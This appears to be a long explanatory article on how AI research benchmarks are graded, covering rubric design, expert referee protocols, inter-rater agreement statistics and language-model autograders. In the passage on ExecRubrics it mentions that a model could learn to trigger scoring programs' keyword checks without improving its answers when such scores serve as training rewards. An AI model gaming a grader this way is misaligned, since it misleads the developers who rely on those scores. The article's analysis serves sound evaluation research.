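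A FrontierScience-Research task is meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours. The questions contain only text, and the models could not browse the web. GPT-5, which tied for first place, also graded the responses. It was instructed to work through the rubric and return one total. LifeSciBench tasks often come with data files or images, and the models could browse freely. An automated grader, not named in the paper, judges each criterion separately. Separate verdicts are easier to audit because a reader who doubts a total can see which criterion to dispute.

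The LifeSciBench results cover five models. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, had an average rubric score of 0.576. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.519 with a pass rate of 25.7%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.515 with a pass rate of 23.6%. The pass rates for GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 were 20.7% and 13.0%. The FrontierScience-Research scores published at its release in December 2025 are out of date. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* page gives 38.3% for Meta's Muse Spark, but lists no other models, so the figure does not come from a side-by-side comparison. FrontierScience-Research has 60 tasks, so each task changes a model's pass rate by 1.7 percentage points.

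A low total on a LifeSciBench task doesn't always reflect poor scientific reasoning. If the task includes attached files or web links, the model may have misread the data and then reasoned sensibly from what it had. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the time on text-only tasks and 28.1% of the time on tasks with files or links. Liu and colleagues saw such gaps most often where a model first had to extract information from a large file or a complex figure.

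Readers of the two papers also have to take the accuracy of the automated grading largely on trust. Wang and colleagues state that model and human judgements did not differ meaningfully, and their guidelines told writers to keep the difference within half a point, but they give no measurements. Liu and colleagues describe having independent experts regrade a sample of responses, and they list the statistics they compared, but they don't report the results. The 453 outside experts judged the task a strong test item in 96.6% of their ratings. This is good evidence that the questions are realistic, but not that the grader awards points correctly.

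OpenAI built FrontierScience, and built LifeSciBench with Tacit Labs. Its own models ranked first on both at release. OpenAI's role could bias the scores in either direction. Discarding questions that OpenAI's models answered well should have lowered those models' FrontierScience scores. But according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, the company designed LifeSciBench to measure and improve that model, and a developer that keeps improving a model against one benchmark tends to raise the model's score on it faster than its general ability. Liu and colleagues disclose OpenAI's role and ask readers to bear it in mind.

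### What a total hides

A mean score and a pass rate can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model scores 7, 7 and 1 on three ten-point tasks, and another scores 6 on all three. With a pass threshold of 7, the first has a mean of 5 and two passes, and the second has a mean of 6 and no passes. Someone who wants finished work should prefer the first model, while a researcher who plans to correct every draft may prefer the second. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* similarly explains that it publishes both numbers because a response can be useful without being complete.

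In LifeSciBench, the models answered each task more than once, so each task has its own pass rate. On 109 of the 750 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points but passed less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that its responses to these tasks were plausible but missed a required constraint, used the wrong evidence or left a calculation unfinished. They may well be right, but the count alone does not establish this, because a task would also be among the 109 if every response scored 65% and lost points only for minor details.

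An average over many tasks can also hide where a model has improved. GPT-Rosalind scored 0.057 higher than GPT-5.5 overall. Its lead was 0.086 on criteria about explaining mechanisms and 0.001 on criteria that required an exact output, such as a DNA sequence.

The total for a single task may not show whether the response answered the question correctly. One LifeSciBench task describes experiments on mice with transplanted human brain immune cells and asks whether the results are enough to support an antibody treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The rubric has 72 points, of which 5 are for concluding that the experiments are not sufficient. The rest are for identifying specific weaknesses, such as the absence of a normal immune system in the mice. A response could list every weakness, conclude that the evidence is sufficient anyway, and score 67 out of 72, or 93%, while one that gave only the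 right conclusion would score 7%. It makes sense for a test of reasoning to give most of the points for reasons, but a score of 93% on this rubric does not show that the model gave the right advice.

### Required criteria and penalties

Required criteria prevent a response from making up for a fatal gap with points earned elsewhere. Pencharz and colleagues total the same rubric in two ways. For the first score, the grader moves up a scale from 0 to 10 and stops at the first level with an unmet requirement. For the second, the grader awards 1 to 4 points for each requirement wherever it appears. If two responses lack the same early component, both might stop at 2 out of 10 on the first score, even though one might have reached 3 with that component and the other 8. Only the second score shows this difference.

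*TwinLab-Bench* is stricter, because each task has a few core items and a run that misses full credit on any of them scores 0. Two further automated checks must confirm every core item that earns full credit, since a single lenient verdict could save a run that should fail. The rubrics also often split a key finding into one item for stating the correct conclusion and another for reaching it from evidence the agent collected during the run, so a lucky guess can earn only the first.

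Sharma and colleagues call criteria with a weight of 4 or 5 mandatory, but their formula adds mandatory and optional criteria into one score, so a long report can miss a mandatory criterion and make up the points on optional ones. They therefore also analyse the two groups separately, noting that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or a sound report that lacks polish.

A badly written criterion does more harm when it is required. If the dye rubric required the cell-free control, C would drop from 4 points to 0, which seems fair. Another answer, D, names both explanations, gives cell death a 60% probability, and proposes counting dead cells with a method that does not involve the dye, predicting a different count for each explanation. This kind of experiment eventually settled the matter in the example, but D would also drop, from 7 points to 0.

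Some rules are too complicated for a plain sum or a short list of requirements. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (*ExecRubrics*, 2026) had language models turn written rubrics into small computer programs. For instance, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, a program can switch to checks for that case, rewarding safe alternatives and deducting points for recommending amoxicillin without a warning. The programs then score responses without a language model, and the fastest set ran about 190 times as fast as the model grader used for comparison.

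The test was to pick the better of two responses, where chance is 50%. The best programs were right 53% of the time for health advice, 91% for arguments and 75% for general requests. A fairly small model that applied the original criteria scored 52%, 76% and 62%, and GPT-5.5 with no rubric scored 64%, 90% and 79%. Each of the programs' figures is the highest of nine variants, which overstates their accuracy. The experiment was a weak test of complex scoring rules, because the basic programs had one function per criterion and added the results. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to trigger the programs' checks, many of which look for particular words or structures, without improving its answer. That danger is greatest when developers use such scores as rewards in training.

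### Mentioned facts, fixed paths and unforeseen ideas

Critics worry that rubrics reward a response for mentioning the right things. Many criteria in the LifeSciBench samples begin with "Identifies", and a grader can award these points whether or not the response uses the fact in an argument. One sample task asks for the one or two most promising treatments for a cervical cancer patient, based on gene activity in the tumour. Its rubric gives 3 points for each of five possible targets. A response that names only the two best, as the question seems to ask, loses the 9 points for the other three.

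Longer responses have more chances to match a criterion. For two of the three agents that Sharma and colleagues tested, the correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28. They could not determine whether the longer reports contained more substance or whether the graders favoured length. A trial that varied length while keeping the information constant would help to distinguish these explanations. *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, OpenAI's announcement of a later benchmark with computed answers, lists freedom from verbosity effects as an advantage over rubrics. Rubric writers can limit the effect of length by penalising errors and padding, or by defining levels that reserve full credit for an explanation. In the dye rubric, the criterion about predictions helps, because a response cannot meet it just by listing controls.

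A rubric may also fix a single path to the solution. In a LifeSciBench task that asks for a review of an analysis of chemical marks on DNA, 10 of the rubric's 68 points are for recommending one particular statistical procedure and 12 are for checking a particular column in a data file. A reviewer who found every problem but proposed other sound remedies could miss both, score 46 out of 68 (68%), and fail. In FrontierScience-Research, the automated grader is instructed to treat the rubric as the gold standard, even if it judges the answer to be right and the rubric wrong. This keeps grading consistent, but it also means that any mistake in the rubric affects every score.

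Evaluators can loosen the rule. The grading instructions in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describe the expert's solution as one possible approach and tell the grader to accept different design choices if they are valid and well justified. The dye rubric could likewise give 3 points for "any test whose result would differ between the two explanations", and Answer D would then score 10. But the grader would need to know enough cell biology to recognise such a test, and one purpose of the rubric was to reduce reliance on the grader's expertise. Broader criteria are fairer to unusual answers but harder to apply consistently.

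Broad criteria do not help much with an idea that nobody foresaw. If a response points out a flaw in the experiment that makes the question moot, a rubric written beforehand will probably have no points for it. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents write papers on open research problems. Scientists set out their criteria before seeing any of the papers, and later judged the papers themselves. The rubrics matched about nine in ten of their ratings on the conditions they had set, but agreement fell to about 69% for their criticisms of scientific quality and impact, with wide margins of error. One expert complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it had motivated the new study. Two rubric items covered nearly the same ground but did not capture this complaint. The paper concludes that rubrics can check necessary conditions, but that judging scientific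 merit still requires an expert.

### Rubrics written by models

Expert rubrics take a lot of labour. Sharma and colleagues spent over 2,800 hours on 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, more than an hour per criterion, even though their writers had general scientific backgrounds and were not specialists in each topic. Language models can produce criteria with far less labour. For *ResearchQA* (2025), which covers 75 academic fields, a model wrote rubric items that required particular findings, depth or citations, drawing partly on survey articles. It then removed duplicates, ranked the rest by importance and kept at most eight per question. Items were dropped if they cited a paper that could not be matched to a Google Scholar entry.

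The evidence on the quality of model-written rubrics is mixed. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) scored the same eight responses to each question with model-written and expert-written rubrics, and found that the scores from the model-written rubrics tracked those from the expert-written ones. However, its questions were about finance, and its method included expert guidance. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase human-written criteria, agreement between automated and human verdicts fell by 15 to 22 percentage points. They suspect that the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement by 1 to 4 points, so extra words can help if they clarify what the writer meant.

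Models can also write rubrics for their own use. In *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving*, an agent system called AutoSciRub uses the literature and the available data to turn a loosely worded research task into specific criteria before starting work. It then checks its report against the criteria and revises whatever falls short. This raised scores by an average of 2 to 3 points on one benchmark, and by 16.8 points on 20 end-to-end research tasks from another, AstaBench.

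*Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), which covers a harder set of AstaBench's end-to-end tasks, describes the tasks' rubrics as lists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent ran a significance test or repeated its experiment. Human annotators had checked that each item was necessary for a valid study, so an agent that plans for such items in advance will often do better research. It will also be better at meeting checklists, so a checklist score cannot show how much of the larger gain comes from better research.

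## How experts grade, and how far they agree

An expert can give credit for a sound idea that no rubric covers, so evaluators usually check cheaper methods against expert grades. But experts often grade the same answer differently. The value of one expert's grade depends on how often and why experts disagree, and evaluators can influence both by how they organise the grading.

### A grading protocol

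Suppose a laboratory has forty answers to questions like the one about the drug and the dye, and wants experts to grade them. A careful procedure has seven steps.

1. Match the graders to the field. A cell biologist who has worked with MTT will know that fresh dye makes a useless control, while a physicist may not. In a narrow field this is difficult, because the few qualified people may have written the question or the work it builds on.
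2. Hide who or what produced each answer. Graders who know that an answer came from a well-known model may read it more generously, or more harshly.
3. Train the graders on shared examples. Everyone grades the same few answers and the group discusses the differences. Answer D, which tests for cell death without the dye, would be a useful example because graders are likely to differ over whether it deserves the points for a control. Grades from the training round don't count toward the results.
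4. Have the graders work independently. If two graders talk first, they produce something closer to one opinion than two, and their agreement is poor evidence of reliability.
5. Record the reasons for each grade. A later reader can then tell a factual dispute (whether a control would work) from a difference in standards (whether a working control needs a better explanation).
6. Adjudicate the disagreements. A third expert decides, or the original graders discuss the answer and settle on a grade. A third expert should not know who gave which grade, a rule that Yeadon and colleagues followed in their physics study.
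7. Keep the original grades. After adjudication every answer has a single grade, and a list of final grades looks the same whether the graders first agreed on all the answers or on half of them.

### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, followed most of these steps in June 2026. Its first batch of problems, in February, had no formal grading. Anyone could try an AI system on the problems and discuss the results on a message board, but the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check, as Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*.

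*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the stricter version. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved in their own research but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Another expert checked each proof. The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. They received 39 solutions instead of 40 because OpenAI server errors left one system without an answer to problem 6.

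Thirty referees, three for each problem, did the grading. The organisers drew them from lists suggested by the problems' authors, and sent each solution to two or three of them under a random animal name such as Ocelot or Badger. The referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask one another mathematical questions for clarification, but had to make their own judgements. Correctness counted most, and they also commented on novelty, writing and citations. Each referee chose one of four verdicts:

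- essentially flawless, if any remaining objections are about style
- minor revisions, if there are a few errors that are easy to correct
- major revisions, if the strategy has a flaw that would take significant work to repair
- reject, if the strategy is not clearly salvageable

The first two verdicts count as passes, so the line between minor and major revisions matters most. When some referees asked where it lay, the editors told them to choose minor revisions if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the fix. The editors added that a correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. They then combined the reports into one verdict for each solution and published the reports as well.

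| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 |

The three university systems are harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and have them check or improve the work. ProofCouncil and the Moonshot Harness relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Momus on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Momus's low score may be partly due to a technical fault. Its developers found signs that timeouts had corrupted at least four calls.

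Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, describes the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The headline's comparison needs some care because the organisers accepted only problems that the human contributors had already solved. They also checked beforehand that several leading models could not solve the ten problems.

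Two errors show why the referees had to come from the right field. On problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only *almost* everywhere. That gap was the main difficulty of the problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have struggled to find it. On problem 4, the same model cited an earlier paper for a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. The paper contains no such theorem, but a grader who didn't know the literature might have accepted the citation.

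The procedure fell short of the ideal in a few ways. Abouzaid and colleagues describe no practice round, so the referees learned where the boundaries between grades lay while they were grading. The editors who set the final verdicts knew which system had produced each solution, although the referees did not. Some referees read several solutions to the same problem and compared them, so a mediocre proof may have looked better beside a terrible one. Richard Schwartz was evidently one of the referees on problem 2. He had contributed the problem, and the solutions borrowed from his paper, in two cases without citing it. Few people could have judged those solutions better, but he was not a disinterested referee.

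Thirty experts spent two days grading, which is 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half per solution. Experience with human papers may help less than one would expect. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Abouzaid describes AI errors that nobody who understood the vocabulary would make.

### Where the referees differed

On problem 1, one referee called ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions to the wording. Both thought the mathematics was correct, and their difference did not affect whether the solution passed.

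The debate over ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 was about mathematics. The proof relied on a supposedly known fact, but one citation for it covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but found only some ideas for one. They split between major revisions and rejection, and the editors chose rejection. Since nobody had repaired the proof, the referees were partly predicting how hard the repair would be, and competent people can easily differ about that.

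The referees of the Moonshot Harness's solution to problem 7, by contrast, agreed that the argument was correct but that the write-up was too poor to publish. Under the editors' rule, the solution received minor revisions and counted as a pass. A pass in this benchmark therefore means that the mathematics is correct or easily corrected, and readers who take it to mean "publishable" will overrate the systems.

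Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system had solved "six or seven" problems, and gave the same range for the number solved by at least one system. The magazine explained that some answers were on the edge of minor revisions. The published verdicts give exact counts, with six problems passed by ProofCouncil and seven passed by at least one system. The editors' summaries describe some split recommendations, but none between a pass and a fail.

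There are still reasons to doubt the exact totals. Problem 3 asked for which values of a probability *p* an inequality always holds. ProofCouncil settled some values and left others open, and all three referees recommended minor revisions. The human solution was also incomplete, since it proved the inequality only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. A referee who insisted on a full answer would have failed ProofCouncil's solution. The number of problems solved by at least one system would then have dropped to six, because no other system passed problem 3.

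ProofCouncil's total could also have been higher. It gave no answer to problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it mainly relied on, solved flawlessly. ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem, so Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that an answer from ProofCouncil would have received the same verdict. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had answered nine problems correctly, two more than in the previous batch, which implies that it scored seven in June.

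The October announcement was about a third batch, which the organisers scored differently. Under the protocol in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and a system that declined to answer got 0, so a bad proof could score lower than no answer. A solution passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports nine passes for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and none for Humanize, which used an open-weight model.

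With separate scores, referees no longer had to decide how much a missing citation should count against a correct proof. Readers can also see that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but that only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. Averaging the referees' scores can hide disagreement, because two referees who both give 0.5 produce the same average as one who gives 1 and one who gives 0. *From Solvers to Research* also warns against pooling the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The same changes make it hard to tell how much of ProofCouncil's rise from June to October was real improvement.

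### Agreement beyond chance

Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate of how often experts agree. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, has far more data. Physicians read a model's response and decided whether it met a given criterion, such as asking for missing information. In the part of the data released for studying the graders, 186 physicians made 60,896 such judgements on 29,511 pairs of response and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

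Agreement on 77.5% of cases sounds respectable, but some of it would occur even if nobody read the responses. The physicians marked 77.0% of the judgements "met". If two graders handed out that label at random, each at this rate, they would both say "met" in 0.77² of cases and both say "not met" in 0.23². Chance agreement is the sum:

*p*ₑ = 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.593 + 0.053 ≈ 0.646

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, exceeds this, as a share of the most it could:

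κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

The physicians' agreement was therefore a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. The calculation assumes every case had two graders, which is true of 94% of them.

Kappa depends on how common each label is. If the physicians had marked half of the judgements "met" and still disagreed on 22.5% of cases, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.55. A benchmark with mostly good responses can therefore have a lower kappa than another with equally careful graders, so it helps to publish the raw agreement and the share of each label alongside kappa.

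A kappa of 0.36 is not unusual in medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites field trials of psychiatric diagnoses in which the kappa for major depression was 0.28. It also cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall and 48% for atypia, a borderline category between harmless and cancerous tissue.

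### Where the variation comes from

To find out why physicians disagreed, Borgohain and Mariathas first divided up the variance of the labels, a measure of how much the labels differ from their average. Their statistical model had one term for how lenient each physician was in general and another for how easy each of the 34 criteria was to meet. The variance that neither term explained was the residual.

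| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

Differences in the physicians' general leniency had little effect on how often they disagreed. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual marking, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Finding and correcting the harsh markers will therefore improve grades very little on data like these.

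The residual that Borgohain and Mariathas treat as noise in the physicians' judgements also includes differences between good and bad responses, even where both physicians saw the difference, because their model has no term for the individual case. For labels like these, kappa approximates the share of the variance that two graders have in common, here about 36%. The criterion accounts for about 16 points of this. The other 20 or so are differences between cases on which the physicians agreed, and are part of the residual. That leaves roughly 60% of the total variance for disagreement about particular cases, still by far the largest part.

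Physicians disagreed most often on borderline responses. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of "met" labels, and found that physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases where this share was above 94%, compared with 38.5% where it was below half, though they agreed again where the share was lowest. The measure itself produces some of this pattern, because a response on which two graders split has a share of 50%. When the researchers estimated quality without the case in question, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

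Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the uncertainty came from missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty.

Surprisingly, medical uncertainty made no difference to how often the physicians disagreed. This does not show that they agree about uncertain medicine, because they were judging whether a response met a criterion. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can agree that a response should have mentioned the uncertainty. The effect of missing context may also come partly from the criteria. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, in the group of cases about seeking context, and it may be hard to judge whether a response asked for enough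 information. The researchers did not vary the context experimentally, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of missing context from the difficulty of applying the criteria.

Even the label for missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Medical specialty, response length and numerical representations of the text helped little or not at all in predicting where graders would disagree. An evaluator therefore cannot easily identify the contested cases in advance and send only those to a second expert.

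### What two graders cannot show

When two graders disagree, there is no majority, and their labels alone don't show whether one of them misread the response or the whole profession is evenly divided.

The overall disagreement rate doesn't show whether most cases have a clear majority label. Suppose that on every case 87% of physicians would give one label and 13% the other. Two physicians picked at random would then disagree about 22.5% of the time (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). They would disagree just as often if physicians were evenly divided on 45% of the cases and unanimous on the rest. In the first situation, a few more graders per case would nearly always reveal the majority label. In the second, almost half of the cases have no majority label, so a benchmark that gives each of them one correct label is partly arbitrary. Having ten physicians grade each of even a few hundred cases would help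 distinguish the two situations.

Agreement between two graders is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 80% of physicians would say that a response meets a criterion, two chosen at random will agree 68% of the time, including the 4% of cases where both take the minority view.

Having two graders each grade a case once also doesn't show how consistent either grader is. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed the same biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. If physicians grading AI responses are similarly inconsistent, much of the apparent disagreement between them comes from each physician's judgement varying from day to day. Evaluations could measure this variation at little extra cost by having the same graders regrade some of their cases a few weeks later.

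### How well peer reviewers agree

In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested the consistency of its reviewing by sending 166 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on about 26% of them. Each committee rejected around half of the papers that the other accepted. Because both accepted roughly a quarter of their papers, they would have agreed on about 63% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.3. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was much larger, and the committees differed on 23% of the papers.

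*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues, 2018) reports even less agreement. In this study, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) under conditions modelled on the real process. Ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, even though all had received the same written instructions. This is good evidence for also having graders practise on shared examples.

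However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers had no really bad ones to agree about. Measures of agreement fall when the work under review is all of similar quality, even if the reviewers are just as careful. The same can happen on a benchmark when every model gives good answers, so a falling kappa may reflect better models rather than worse grading.

Neither study closely parallels First Proof. Conference reviewers judge whether a paper is important enough for a limited number of places, and grant reviewers judge research that nobody has done yet. A referee checking a proof looks for a gap, which either exists or doesn't, and can point to it if it does. One would expect proof referees to agree more than these reviewers do, and the June reports mostly bear this out, with many unanimous verdicts. Grading a proposed experiment is probably closer to grant review,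 because the grader has to guess how the experiment would turn out.

### Averaging disagreement or reporting it

One response to all this is to treat disagreement as noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein take this view in their book *Noise* (2021), which separates a judge's general leniency from case-by-case reactions and from variation between one occasion and the next. If graders' errors are independent, averaging reduces them. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *n* graders, when one grader has reliability *r*, is

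*r*ₙ = *nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With HealthBench's *r* of 0.36, the reliability of the average score is 0.53 for two graders, 0.74 for five and 0.85 for ten. The first few extra graders help most, and getting close to 1 would take more physicians than most evaluators can pay for.

The formula assumes that the evaluator wants to know the average, but when graders hold two different, defensible standards, the average may describe neither. Aroyo and Welty argue in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that disagreement can indicate ambiguous material or vague instructions. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping all the labels for each case, so that a reader can tell whether a model was wrong or matched the view of a minority of physicians. They also suggest scoring contested and uncontested cases separately.

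Which view fits depends on what the graders disagree about. If one referee finds a gap in a proof that another misses, averaging their scores makes little sense. The second referee should look at the gap, and can find it from the first referee's recorded reasons. The referees' doubts about problem 8 are more useful to a reader than any average because they show where work is missing and that the argument might be repairable. If physicians disagree about how cautious a response should be, more discussion may not produce a single right answer, and the disagreement should be reported as the result. Averaging is most useful for small, unsystematic differences, such as whether an explanation deserves 6 points or 7.

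Reporting every disagreement can also give careless grading the same standing as a considered minority opinion, and it lets a developer with a poor score claim that the experts were divided. It helps to ask graders for their reasons and to have them grade the same answers again, because a grader who cannot defend a mark, or who reverses it a month later, probably did not have a settled view.

When graders disagree because a question omits a detail such as the patient's age or medication, adding that detail may help more than hiring a third physician. If the question is meant to test whether the model notices the omission, the detail has to stay out, and the grading criterion should specify what the model needs to ask.

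## How language models apply rubrics

First Proof's referees spent about a day and a half on each solution. That is impractical for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, so a language model usually applies the rubric, and the published scores are only as reliable as the model's grading.

### From prompt to score

The automated grader receives a prompt with the question, the response, the rubric and sometimes a reference solution. The prompt specifies the format of the grader's reply so that a short program can extract the points and add them. For example, Answer C to the dye question names both explanations but proposes a useless experiment. A correct reply awards it 2, 0, 0 and 2 points, and the program reports a total of 4 out of 10.

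Evaluators can ask a model for the whole grade at once, as in FrontierScience-Research, or for a verdict on each criterion, as in LifeSciBench, where each response needs about 25 verdicts. They also decide which scores the model may give. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) let models give a proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, although the human graders used the whole scale from 0 to 7. A proof worth 4 or 5 therefore had to get 1 or 6, and 6 counted as a pass. In one test, a panel of three models unanimously passed 45 proofs that the human graders had failed, including 32 that the humans had given a 4 or 5.

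### Checking a grader against experts

Evaluators test an automated grader on responses that experts have also graded. If *g*ᵢ is the experts' score for response *i*, *ĝ*ᵢ is the grader's score, and there are *n* responses, two basic measures are

mean absolute error = Σ |*ĝ*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ| / *n*

bias = Σ (*ĝ*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ) / *n*

The mean absolute error is the average size of the grader's errors, and the bias shows whether its scores tend to be too high (positive) or too low (negative). Pass/fail agreement is the share of responses that the grader and the experts both pass or both fail. Many studies also report a correlation, which measures whether the grader gives higher scores to the responses that experts rate higher.

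A grader's scores can correlate highly with experts' scores even when they are all too high. Suppose experts give four proofs 1, 2, 4 and 5 points out of 7, and a lenient grader gives them 3, 4, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, but every score is 2 points too high. If the pass threshold is 6, the lenient grader passes two proofs that the experts failed. A second grader gives the same proofs 2, 1, 5 and 4. Its correlation is lower, at 0.8, but its mean absolute error is 1 instead of 2, its bias is 0, and it fails all four proofs, as the experts did.

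*REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade olympiad proofs from 0 to 7 with a single prompt and no reference solution. On proofs from the evaluation site MathArena, its scores correlated with the human grades at 0.665, but the mean absolute error was 2.3 points. Giving every proof the average grade would have produced a smaller error, 1.87. The model was fairly accurate on proofs that were correct or nearly so, but it overrated proofs that humans had given 0 to 4 points. It would therefore have done well on a pass/fail test despite giving incomplete work far too much credit.

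Partial credit is hard to assign because the grader has to know how much of the proof is missing. A grader that can prove the theorem another way may still be unable to tell how far an attempt has got. *REFGRADER* addresses this with five model calls. The model groups known solutions by approach, finds the group closest to the attempt, breaks the matching solution into its main steps, divides the 7 points among those steps, and then grades the attempt. This workflow agreed with human grades better than grading with a single prompt did.

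Pass/fail agreement can also mislead when most responses fail. In Grayzel's main sample of 200 proofs, a program that failed every proof would have agreed with the human graders 71.5% of the time but had a kappa of 0.

### One prompt or several

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested whether it helps to split the grading up. Their report, from the research organisation RAND, uses four datasets with expert grades: school essays, answers to biology questions, transcripts of agents trying to order a DNA sequence from a supplier, and responses to harmful requests, graded by how far the model complied. The five methods were:

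- one prompt with the full rubric
- one prompt with a longer rubric, which a model had rewritten
- a separate call for each item on an expert's list, with the points added up
- a tree of weighted criteria, into which a model had broken the rubric
- a prompt that a program had tuned to grade model-written examples accurately

The table gives the mean absolute error for GPT-4.1 as a percentage of the scale.

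| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric, one prompt | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| Expert items, one by one | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Model-made criteria | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| Tuned prompt | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

The single prompt had the lowest error on three datasets and nearly matched the lowest on the essays. The report also credits it with cutting error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that range comes from comparisons with weaker graders, not with the other methods. GPT-4.1 had a 9-point advantage over the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA orders and a 25-point advantage over Prometheus 1, an older model built for grading, on the harmful requests. Both weaker models also had the full rubric in one prompt, so these figures measure the benefit of a better model.

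Some of the complicated methods may have malfunctioned. On the DNA orders, the tuned prompt produced the same 18.8% error with four different models, which suggests that the grades hardly depended on how each model interpreted the transcript. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuning fitted the made-up examples too closely.

Much of the difference probably comes from the type of rubric, so these results don't necessarily show that benchmarks such as LifeSciBench are wrong to grade one criterion at a time. LifeSciBench's experts wrote separate criteria from the start, whereas in the RAND study a model had to turn a general description of good work into criteria, and a program then set the weights using 85 model-written examples. A scale can lose its meaning when it is split up this way. The score for a harmful request was the number of human graders, out of three, who judged that the model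 had complied, and no sum of sub-criteria corresponds to that. Sharma and colleagues also found that agreement with humans fell when a model expanded their criteria.

The choice of model mattered when items were graded separately, a method closer to LifeSciBench's. The biology answers came with expert lists of 1 to 22 items. Grading the items separately lowered the error of all three smaller models, with the largest drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26.3% to 15.5%. It raised the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o by one or two percentage points. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have trouble keeping track of many criteria at once, but there were only 48 answers, and only Haiku's change was clearly larger than the margins of error.

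The task also mattered. On the DNA orders, item-by-item grading did worse than the single prompt with all five models, perhaps because success in a long procedure depends on how the steps fit together. The study is a good reason to try the single prompt first, but all five models are now old and none was a reasoning model, so it does not settle how a current model should apply a 25-item scientific rubric.

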